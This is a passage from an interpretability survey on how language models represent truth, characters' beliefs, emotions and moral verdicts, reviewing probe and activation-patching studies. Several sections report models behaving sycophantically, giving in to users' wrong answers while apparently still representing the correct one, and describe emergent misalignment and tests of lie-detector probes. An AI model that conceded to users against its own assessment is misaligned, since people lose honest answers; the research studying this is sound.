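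Laurito and colleagues say that their method, cluster normalisation, can't tell a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating. They asked a model about common misconceptions, using a prompt that presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. The prompt raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%. Most of the gain came from the instructions to be careful, which raised accuracy to 73% without the professor. Cluster normalisation made no real difference, because the prompt had changed the knowledge signal itself and there was no separate opinion to remove.

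### Truth directions in context

Even a probe trained on correct labels may respond to what the text has just asserted. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes on answers to school science questions, then put other statements before the answers. For one probe on a small Llama 2 model, the average probability of an answer was 0.50 with no statements before it, 0.78 after supporting statements and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

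Relevant statements moved the probe's output, which is a sensible response to evidence, but unrelated statements and even random characters moved it about as far. When the researchers included relevant statements in the training data, the effect of irrelevant text fell to a little over half that of relevant text.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on what the text says about a statement or on its own estimate of whether the statement is true. They changed the label on a supporting statement from "correct" to "incorrect". This change shouldn't matter if the model relies on its own estimate, but if it relies on the text, the support should disappear or reverse. In one pair of models, the instruction-tuned version relied more on the text in its later layers. A moral claim in a prompt could have a similar effect. For example, "reading a diary is fine" could shift how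 the model represents later claims about Owen, but they didn't test moral claims.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted one direction for factuality and another for ethics in Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with no conversation before them. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. Scores along both directions flipped, so unethical answers scored as more "ethical" than ethical ones.

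Telling a model to say the opposite doesn't change what it would say about the same act in a fresh conversation, so the ethics direction was not tracking the model's own assessment. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such directions may track which answer is appropriate to give, which is normally also the true or ethical one.

After opposite-day examples were added to its training data to repair it, the factuality direction still flipped for questions about consciousness when the model had claimed to be conscious earlier in the conversation. Basic science questions were mostly unaffected. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the direction swung back and forth as each side spoke. It changed much less after the model had written an openly fictional story on the same theme. So a claim may affect the factuality direction more when the model has played the role of someone making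 it than when the claim only appears in a story.

### Playing a character who is wrong

Role-play doesn't always move the truth direction this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, with false statements the character would have rejected.

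When prompted to play a character, the model identified itself as that character every time, but the character's false beliefs still did not score as true. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these beliefs by only 0.05. Role-play lowered the scores of false statements, but less for those the character would have accepted. This held for all 15 characters under both prompting and fine-tuning.

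It isn't clear why these results are so much milder than the DeepMind ones. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, but scoring them in the model's turn made little difference. The DeepMind study used longer conversations and asked about the model itself, which may be part of the reason.

Training can also change a model's internal representations. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In a Llama model trained this way, a probe's scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators rose by 0.28. Endorsing a perpetrator is close to a moral claim, but the probe was trained on factual statements, so the shift is weak evidence about moral judgment.

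The most direct test of truth probes against a character's beliefs is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In it, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This is close to the definition of the model's own assessment in Section 1. They collected answers from Llama 3.3 70B as an assistant and as characters such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged, and tested whether probes could tell correct answers from false ones in three situations:

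- **Character speaks:** both answers follow the prompt that sets up the character, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the prompt.
- **Private belief:** the prompt says that a character believes a falsehood, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but doesn't require her to say so.
- **Format rule:** the prompt asks for square brackets, and only the false answer uses them.

Each score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers higher.

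| What the probe learned from | Character speaks | Private belief | Format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe: facts, plus questions where the instructions demand the false answer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

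Nora's private belief misled only some of the earlier probes, but the brackets misled all four in the table. These probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe did better because its training data included cases where the true answer violated the instructions.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate a model's view from a character's. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, and most people also know that the Moon landing was real, so their probe could be tracking the model's belief, the truth or common knowledge. Other confounders may remain. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the private-belief and format tests but 0.17 when a character was speaking.

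A conversation partner can also shift a truth direction without asking the model to play a role. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two language models worked together on a task, and one model's assertion changed how the other represented whether a proposition was true. This may be related to sycophancy, models' tendency to adopt a user's opinion.

### Storing a belief and selecting whose it is

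A model that can answer questions about both a character's belief and the facts must somehow distinguish the two. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the mechanism by giving models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and having them complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Using a form of activation patching, they found small sets of directions that controlled the answer.

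One set, at the colour word, stored the colour, and copying it from a text with a different colour changed the answer. But a set that the researchers had trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95% of the effect in the main tests, so it stored the colour without marking whether it was the one Anna believed in or the real one.

Another set, at the end of the question, selected which colour to report. When the researchers copied this set from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the model gave the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never the colour from the other text. The set that selected belief and the set that selected reality were nearly at right angles. When the researchers removed the set that selected belief from OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on Anna's belief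 fell from 96% to zero.

A probe at the colour word nevertheless classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief or from reality. This is another case where a probe finds information that the component controlling the answer doesn't carry. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026), reports the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other points in time.

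If models represent moral verdicts the way they represent colours, the "fine" in "his uncle says this was fine" and the "fine" in the narrator's own voice would fill the same slot. A probe on that word could then detect the verdict but not whose it is. The comparison is limited because the text in the colour case states both the believed colour and the real one, whereas Owen's story may not state the model's own verdict, so the model has to infer it.

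Models' answers don't always separate what someone believes from what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested prompts in which a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false. In the 2026 study, accuracy averaged over ten models was up to 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, but the gap shrank or reversed with some verbs. A model's assessment of a claim can therefore distort its report of what somebody else believes, which is the reverse of the Alice problem.

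### Two speakers with different emotions

Emotions are closer to moral attitudes than cup colours are, because approval and disapproval often come with feeling. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they then averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

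These stories couldn't show how the model distinguishes two people's emotions, so the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random. For example, an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions were uncorrelated, averaging should not mix them in the way Section 2 described.

The researchers then built four sets of directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the model was processing:

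| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The model's directions for an emotion depended on whether the emotion belonged to the present speaker or the other speaker, rather than to the human or the assistant. The direction for the human's anger during the human's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. For the same emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly at right angles.

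Neither set of directions was specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers got very similar directions when they replaced the two names with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and again when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. They caution that they may have missed directions specific to the assistant.

Neither set of directions represents only one person's feelings. The other-speaker directions seem to include how the present speaker might react. The original story directions, which resemble the present-speaker ones, can differ from what the speaker expresses. In one prompt, a cheerful user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues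 interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A moral direction could behave the same way, becoming active in response to danger or harm while the speaker expresses only approval.

### The search for a lasting emotion

The directions above track the emotion that matters at a given point in the text. The researchers also looked for a representation of one character's emotion that would stay active even when the character was talking about something else. They wrote dialogues in which a character showed an emotion, hid it, or had no occasion to express it because the conversation was about a neutral topic, a story or other people. They trained one probe on all these dialogues to pick the character's emotion from 15 options.

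On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39% of the time for neutral topics and 71 to 83% of the time for the rest, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

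One proposed explanation is that the model may not keep a person's emotion constantly active, because it can retrieve the emotion when needed. Each of 16 short texts described two people with different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, for example as "her", the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. A lasting record could also exist in a form that linear probes can't detect.

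### What this suggests about moral verdicts

Sofroniew and colleagues did not test moral claims, so extending their findings on emotion to morality is an inference. If models represent approval the way they represent emotions, they could have separate directions for the present speaker's approval and the other speaker's. A researcher could then distinguish a user's approval of an act from the assistant's disapproval, even if both appeared in the same conversation.

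But the model doesn't always endorse the present speaker's view. Suppose a user says that reading the diary was fine, and the assistant replies that it was wrong. Later, the user asks the assistant to write the uncle's lines for a play.

| Text the model is processing | Present speaker's verdict | Model, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| User defends reading the diary | fine | wrong |
| Assistant objects | wrong | wrong |
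| Assistant writes the uncle's lines | fine | wrong |

In ordinary chats the assistant mostly speaks for itself, as in the second row. A probe trained on the assistant's turns would therefore seem to detect the model's own assessment even if it detected only the current speaker's view. Testing the probe on cases like the third row would expose this mistake. Researchers could also train a preference probe on one persona and test it on another.

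The choice of which token to probe also matters. If the model retrieves attitudes only when they are needed, the uncle's approval may be undetectable through most of a story and reappear at "his uncle" or "he". A probe that found nothing at the last word of the story wouldn't show that the model didn't represent his view.

Moral verdicts may work more like beliefs than emotions. An emotion belongs to somebody, whereas a speaker can use a moral sentence without condemning anything (Section 1). If verdicts work like beliefs, the colour experiments suggest that a verdict would have the same direction whoever held it, and that the model would select the holder when answering a question. If they work like emotions, the emotion experiments suggest that the direction would change with whose turn it is. A researcher could test this by having the user and the assistant condemn the same act in the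 same words, then checking whether the direction for the user's condemnation stays the same when the assistant starts to speak.

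## How a speaker's attitude changes the model's verdict

A model may track whose verdict is whose even though one verdict influences another. For example, it could represent that the uncle approves of reading the diary, and then answer more leniently when a user asks whether Owen did wrong. An attitude is readable if a probe can predict it from the activations, and it is used if changing the activations that carry it changes the model's answer.

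### The same event told three ways

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested both in *Decoded but Unused*, using 100 moral dilemmas from two fantasy series, *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each dilemma. They gave these accounts to the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and to the version tuned to follow instructions, and compared how strongly each version favoured "Yes" over "No" as its verdict.

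| Measurement | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe for slant | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between slant and judgment, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probe classified texts as sympathetic or condemning from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Konrad and colleagues always tested it on a dilemma they had left out of its training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the probe easily detected the slant in both versions.

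A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" shows which answer it favours. The shift measures the effect on the answer as this difference for the sympathetic text minus the same difference for the condemning one. A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. Some very large shifts raise the tuned model's average, but its median shift of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by about 900.

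The cosine measures how closely the slant direction aligns with the judgment direction. The slant direction is the average activation for sympathetic texts minus the average for condemning ones. The judgment direction is the model's output weights for "Yes" minus those for "No", so moving the final activations along it makes "Yes" more likely. A cosine of zero means the slant doesn't directly favour either answer. In the base model, the cosine stayed within about 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers, which is no larger than the cosines in the tuned model between slant and irrelevant pairs such as "cat" minus "dog".

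These results don't show whether the tuned model uses the slant, so Konrad and colleagues tested this directly. They found the ten attention heads whose output at the last token pushed hardest towards "Yes" for sympathetic texts. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all the texts, which removed any information about the slant from those outputs. The shift fell by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

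Konrad and colleagues also used activation patching, copying the last token's activations at layer 20 from one run into another. Copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic run closed 89% of the gap between the two answers, while copying in the opposite direction closed 52%. They attribute the difference to the model's tendency to answer "No" to these dilemmas. Its average score was about −12 for condemning texts, −8 for abstract ones and 0.1 for sympathetic ones, so on average the model was undecided even when the telling was sympathetic.

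They conclude that the base model already represents the slant and that instruction tuning connects this representation to the answer.

The cosine adds less support than it seems to. A model computes its answer from the last layer's activations, so if two texts get the same answer score, those activations can't differ much along the judgment direction. A cosine near zero in the base model's last layer therefore largely repeats the finding that its answer score didn't shift. In the tuned model, slant also aligns more with the word "Yes" than with a moral verdict. It had a cosine of 0.31 with "Yes" minus "No", but only 0.09 with "right" minus "wrong" and 0.07 with "justified" minus "unjustified", not far above the 0.05 for "north" minus "south".

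### Was the base model answering the question?

After a question, a base model might predict another question or commentary instead of an answer, in which case its preference between "Yes" and "No" is weak evidence of any verdict. The lack of a shift would be more informative if the same model clearly favoured "Yes" for plainly good acts and "No" for plainly bad ones.

Base models do respond to moral content with some prompts. Liga and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of seven models on prompts ending in "is morally", and patching attention heads changed the answer even in the base versions. Tuning made these effects 13 to 48% smaller in four small models and changed them by between −14% and +20% in three larger ones. It hardly changed how the effect was divided among the heads. The prompts varied the act and not anyone's attitude to it, so these findings don't contradict the result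 about slant. But they suggest that a base model can use moral information when it only has to finish a sentence.

Calling the slant "unused" also needs qualifying, because Konrad and colleagues tested only one use. A base model probably needs the slant to continue a sympathetic story sympathetically, even if the slant has no effect on its "Yes" or "No" verdicts.

Their comparison of base and tuned models covers only one pair. They also measured the shift in nine more tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It was positive in all of them, from 3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in the largest Qwen model. The shift is therefore not unique to the tuned Gemma model, but without the base versions these results can't show that tuning caused it. Yu and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of some of these models and found that later training rearranges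 moral structure but doesn't introduce it. That supports the claim that the representation exists before tuning, but not the claim that the base model doesn't use it.

The replications also show that the cosine poorly predicts the size of the effect. The cosine peaked at 0.25 in the Llama model and 0.31 in Gemma, but Llama's shift was less than a third as large as Gemma's.

### Attitude or facts?

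The sympathetic and condemning texts differ in the facts they describe as well as in attitude. In one dilemma from *Game of Thrones*, a servant called Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic version, he is brave and does not hesitate. In the condemning version, he doesn't understand what is happening, cannot refuse, and dies because his companions use him and leave. If asked whether "these actions" were justified, a reader would be judging Hodor's sacrifice in the first text and his companions' treatment of him in the second, and could consistently answer "Yes" and then "No".

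The abstract versions aren't a neutral baseline either. In a dilemma from *Attack on Titan*, a leader kills most of the world's population to save his own people. He narrates the sympathetic version, saying there was no other way, and a refugee boy who dies in the attack narrates the condemning one. The abstract version adds that a smaller demonstration of the weapon would have been enough, which is a strong reason to condemn the leader.

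Konrad and colleagues ran several controls, but none of them holds the facts constant:

- With style, length and emotional vocabulary matched, the shift was 10.78 in ten dilemmas.
- With names replaced by labels such as "Servant H", it was 6.19 in 40 dilemmas, compared with 8.96 for the originals.
- With pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of things like food and weather in place of the dilemmas, the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02, so general pleasantness doesn't explain the alignment.

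Facts can change a model's verdict even when nobody in the prompt gives an opinion. Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas without opinions and found that adding details such as the benefits of breaking a moral rule made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. They then built a direction for each kind of detail from the difference between the activations with and without it. Subtracting this direction in a Llama model cancelled or even reversed the shift. The slant direction comes from a similar difference between activations, so it could be partly a direction for mitigating facts.

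The exceptions support the same conclusion. In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the tuned Gemma model shifted towards "No" when the story was told sympathetically, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer was the narrator. The published averages imply a mean shift of about −5 for these 15. A model that simply adopted the narrator's attitude would have shifted towards "Yes". Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model's sensitivity to framing depends on the act described, not the narrator's stance. If so, their slant direction may not reliably track a speaker's attitude. Activations along a similar direction fitted to stories about Owen might change with the news that his sister is missing but not with "his uncle says this was fine".

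Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, avoided the problem by keeping the dilemma fixed and changing only who was said to hold a view about it. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then repeated each dilemma with a different answer planted in the prompt, presented as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o preferred the planted answer to its original one in 91% of cases when the prompt called it the model's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. In five mostly newer models, the figure for answers presented as the model's own was only 12 to 42%. An attributed view can therefore change a moral verdict without any change in the facts, though the effect seems weaker in newer models. Wang and Koch measured only answers, so the experiment can't show how the attributed view influenced them.

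Their planted answers also make it harder to tell attributed claims from endorsed ones. "Your previous answer was 2" falsely attributes an answer to the model, but the model may then defend that answer as its own. In cases where the model had adopted the planted answer, GPT-4o still favoured it 26% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% of the time, when the researchers argued for the answer the model had originally preferred. Someone who saw only these later replies would think the model had endorsed the planted answer all along.

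### Adding an attitude and removing it

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it, which shows whether it is enough to produce the effect, or by removing it, which shows whether the effect depends on it. The two tests can give different results.

*Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the Gemma study with 40 dilemmas, reports that adding the average slant direction reproduced less than 5% of the gap between the verdicts. In the later version, Konrad and colleagues took four directions that captured most of the difference between the tellings at layer 20, made them perpendicular to the judgment direction, and removed them. This cut the shift by 82%, while removing four random directions cut it by at most 23%. So at layer 20 the slant affects the eventual answer through directions separate from the judgment direction, and a single average direction captures little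 of it.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found the opposite pattern. To study sycophancy, they prompted a Gemma-2 model to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The model's replies in the three conditions were hard to tell apart, but a probe separated the activations perfectly from layer 14 onward. Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, yet removing them from an approval-seeking run had an effect of less than 7%. Jain and colleagues think the model stores the information redundantly, so other parts of the activations can make up for what is removed.

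| What the researchers tested | Probe accuracy | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of a moral story | 97% | under 5% | 82% |
| Approval-seeking | 100% | 98% | under 7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the slant experiments added one direction but removed four. Still, a researcher who had only added the slant, or only removed approval-seeking, would have wrongly concluded that the model hardly uses it.

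Jain and colleagues could separate the kinds of agreement best at layer 18, but removing the directions there had little effect. Removing them had the most effect four to eight layers later. The layer where an attitude is easiest to read may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

### When the speaker is the user

In sycophancy, the attitude comes from the person the model is talking to. Research on the internal mechanisms of sycophancy mostly uses factual questions, because researchers need to know which answer is correct.

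In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 64% of the time on average, and every model chose it at least 47% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference. Models agreed with an expert's view about 14% more often when it was phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe". If moral opinions work in the same way, a user who says that reading the diary was fine will influence the model more than one who reports that the uncle thinks so.

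Three of the seven models have no instruction tuning, so a stated opinion can change a base model's answer. This seems to conflict with the result for the base Gemma model, which showed no shift. But a base model might choose B only because the letter just appeared in the prompt, without representing anyone's opinion.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the opinion takes effect. This method applies the model's output step to the activations of an earlier layer, showing roughly which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, no answer stood out in the first ten layers. The correct answer pulled ahead at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it did contain one, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and the correct answer never gained a strong lead.

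They then copied activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it, which reduced agreement with the user by 36% in the Llama model. Copying the other way raised agreement to 47%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the activations largely determine the answer. The patching therefore confirms that the two runs end in different answers, but it is little evidence of where in the model the opinion changed the answer. The better evidence for layers 16 to 19 comes from the logit lens, which is only observational.

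Models may process moral opinions differently. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared how models give in to users on facts and on opinions. In their conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, such as that mathematics is too abstract to be worth learning. The assistant disagrees, and the user replies with something like "No, that's not right." The researchers recorded whether the model then gave in, and trained probes to detect this from its activations. The scores below work like those for the truth probes in Section 3, so guessing gives 0.5.

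| Trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in much the same way, but Llama does not. The directions for the two had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering gave similar results. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19.

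This finding comes from the same Llama model as the logit-lens result, which makes that result harder to extend to morals. A user's opinion may displace a moral verdict at different layers from those where it displaces a fact. The opinions in Baez and colleagues' study weren't specifically moral either, and sycophancy about morals might be a third kind that differs from both.

The probes also read the activations after the model had finished its reply, when it had often already written something like "You're right". A classifier given only the text scored 0.84 to 0.97, so the probes may have detected the wording of a concession rather than the process that led to it.

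### Does the earlier assessment survive?

When a model gives in to a user, it might still represent the answer it would otherwise have given, or the user's opinion might have kept that answer from forming.

The logit lens suggests that the correct answer never forms, since it didn't gain a strong lead at any layer. But the lens only detects when the model is ready to produce a particular answer, so the model could represent the correct answer in some other form, much as the activations in the Alice experiment still separated good reviews from bad ones when Alice's opinion was more prominent.

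Other results suggest that the assessment does form. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It used only science questions that a model usually got right without pressure, so that giving in to the user couldn't be due to ignorance. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and then suggested a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model at first strongly favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and switched to the user's answer.

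This switch was part of a wider pattern in which Duszenko's models seem to have given in gradually as they reasoned. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted whether the model would give in with only 55 to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 73 to 78% at the sentence that committed the model to the user's answer. The weak result at the end of the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt had no effect.

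*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a failure that occurs even later, in which a model under pressure reasons to the correct answer and then gives a different one. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable next token just after the reasoning ended.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, which would also mean that the model still detects the user's mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that researchers found the shared heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably respond to truth rather than opinion. This objection is a bigger problem for explaining sycophancy than for the claim that the model still detects the mistake, because that claim predicts that heads will respond to truth even while the model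 agrees with a falsehood.

These findings may be compatible. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and asked for a single letter, so the model could not work out its own answer first. Reasoning models can do so, and can then abandon that answer later. Whether a model keeps its own assessment may therefore depend on when the opinion appears and how much the model writes before its final answer.

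The evidence on moral verdicts comes from models' behaviour. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were first asked to comment on "the narrator's actions", then given each post as if the user had written it. Models that had criticised the narrator often did not criticise the user for the same act. This happened in 28% of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for a Llama model. It was much rarer for a model to criticise the user after not criticising the narrator.

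The user's version didn't ask the models to judge anything, and Li and colleagues counted any reply that didn't imply wrongdoing as "not wrong". Some verdicts may therefore be missing because of tact, or because nobody asked for one. The experiment can't show whether the models privately still disapproved, or whether the criticism was still present in their activations.

The two possibilities have different consequences for a researcher who wants to read a model's endorsed claims from its activations. Suppose Owen himself tells the model that reading the diary was fine, and the model agrees, although it would have called the act wrong if nobody had offered an opinion.

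If the model's earlier assessment persists, its activations still represent the act as wrong even though its reply agrees with Owen. A good probe for the model's own assessment should then keep outputting "wrong" while Owen argues, and the model's agreement would be what Hare called lip service. A probe that switched to "fine" would be tracking Owen's attitude or the coming reply.

If the model never forms the assessment, that test is unfair, because a probe that switches to "fine" may be correctly detecting the only verdict the model has reached in this conversation. The model would reach the verdict "wrong" only in a conversation without Owen's opinion, so the researcher would have to start a new one to find it.

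## How a model forms its own verdict

If Owen doesn't give his opinion, the model has to judge the diary reading from the act alone. Two studies from 2026 investigate how models reach such judgments. One traces how models complete sentences such as "Mocking a crying child is morally", and the other examines which of two tasks a chat model prefers.

### One set of heads for every kind of judgment

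"Mocking a crying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, judges somebody's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that pushes the answer towards "wrong" could be responding to any of these. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that invite other judgments in the same form:

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
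| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
| Taste | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic |

Five people who didn't know the intended categories chose the better version of each pair and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each standard. The researchers kept 227 of the 242 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 were for the other standards, and 40 were about things such as harvests that don't involve anyone's conduct. The moral pairs had an average morality rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs for other standards, so the raters saw the contrast clearly.

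Each prompt ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The researchers scored the model's verdict as *S*, the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 condemning ones. In the patching experiment from Section 1, which copied one head's output from the better version into the worse one, the effect of head *h* is the change in this score:

*e*(*h*) = *S*(worse version with the copied output) − *S*(worse version).

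Comparing these effects directly would be misleading. In a small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on control pairs about things, but it is unlikely that most of the model specialises in morality. The average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times as large as on these controls, but only 1.03 times as large as on controls that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. Most of the apparent specialisation therefore came from differences in form or subject between the moral pairs and the original controls.

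The researchers dealt with this by dividing each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair:

share(*h*) = |*e*(*h*)| / Σ|*e*(*h*′)|.

In this example with invented numbers, the effects are twice as large on the moral pair, but the ten heads under study have the same share of the total on both:

| | Ten heads | All other heads | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral pair | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
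| Etiquette pair | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |

The ratio of the two shares is 1, so the ten heads do not specialise in morality. A ratio of 2 would mean that they carry twice as large a share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs.

Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in an earlier search and measured their shares on the new pairs. Across the 14 models, the ratio of their share for moral standards to their share for other standards averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, then, the heads carried a slightly smaller share for moral pairs. Their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they weren't simply responding to the word.

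What the heads carry doesn't seem to depend on there being conduct to judge. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or etiquette. People don't condemn someone for losing a raffle, so it would be a mistake to call what these heads carry disapproval, whether the model's own or someone else's.

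### What the heads contribute

The models also rely on these heads when they judge sentences that the researchers didn't write. Liga and colleagues tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, half of them labeled acceptable. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

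The ranking of the scenarios changed less than the strength of the verdicts. With one of the prompts, the chance that a model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, so other parts of the model evidently produce much of the judgment.

The result is weaker for choices. The researchers showed each model the two versions of a pair as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option". Removing the heads reduced the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24%, against 5% for random heads. But only 6 of the 14 models showed a larger effect from removing these heads than from removing any of the random sets tried, and in two models the preference grew. A claim that a model endorses should show up in both its answers and its choices, but the heads behind its stated verdict may only partly explain what it chooses.

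In nearly all models, judgments by moral and other standards reached the last token at the same layer or within one layer of each other. The researchers measured this by copying activations one layer at a time and finding where half of the difference between the better and worse versions had reached that token. This happened about halfway through the model when the word "morally" was absent and about two thirds of the way through when it was present.

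Moral judgements and judgements by other standards also share a direction. The researchers subtracted the average activation for worse versions from the average for better ones, once for moral pairs and once for pairs based on the other standards. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding a direction built from both kinds of pair made all 14 models more favourable towards every kind of phrase, including those about harvests. So contrasting right acts with wrong ones may produce something close to a general direction for good and bad.

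Models still represent which standard applies. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they favoured the raters' standard 81 to 92% of the time. They could do this even when two scenarios differed only in who was endangered. For example, "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is mostly a moral matter, while forgetting your own is mostly imprudent. In the median model, the moral words were more probable for the version that endangered someone else in 84% of such comparisons. This information had only a small effect on the verdict, as Section 1 described.

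### Features that follow the word "morally"

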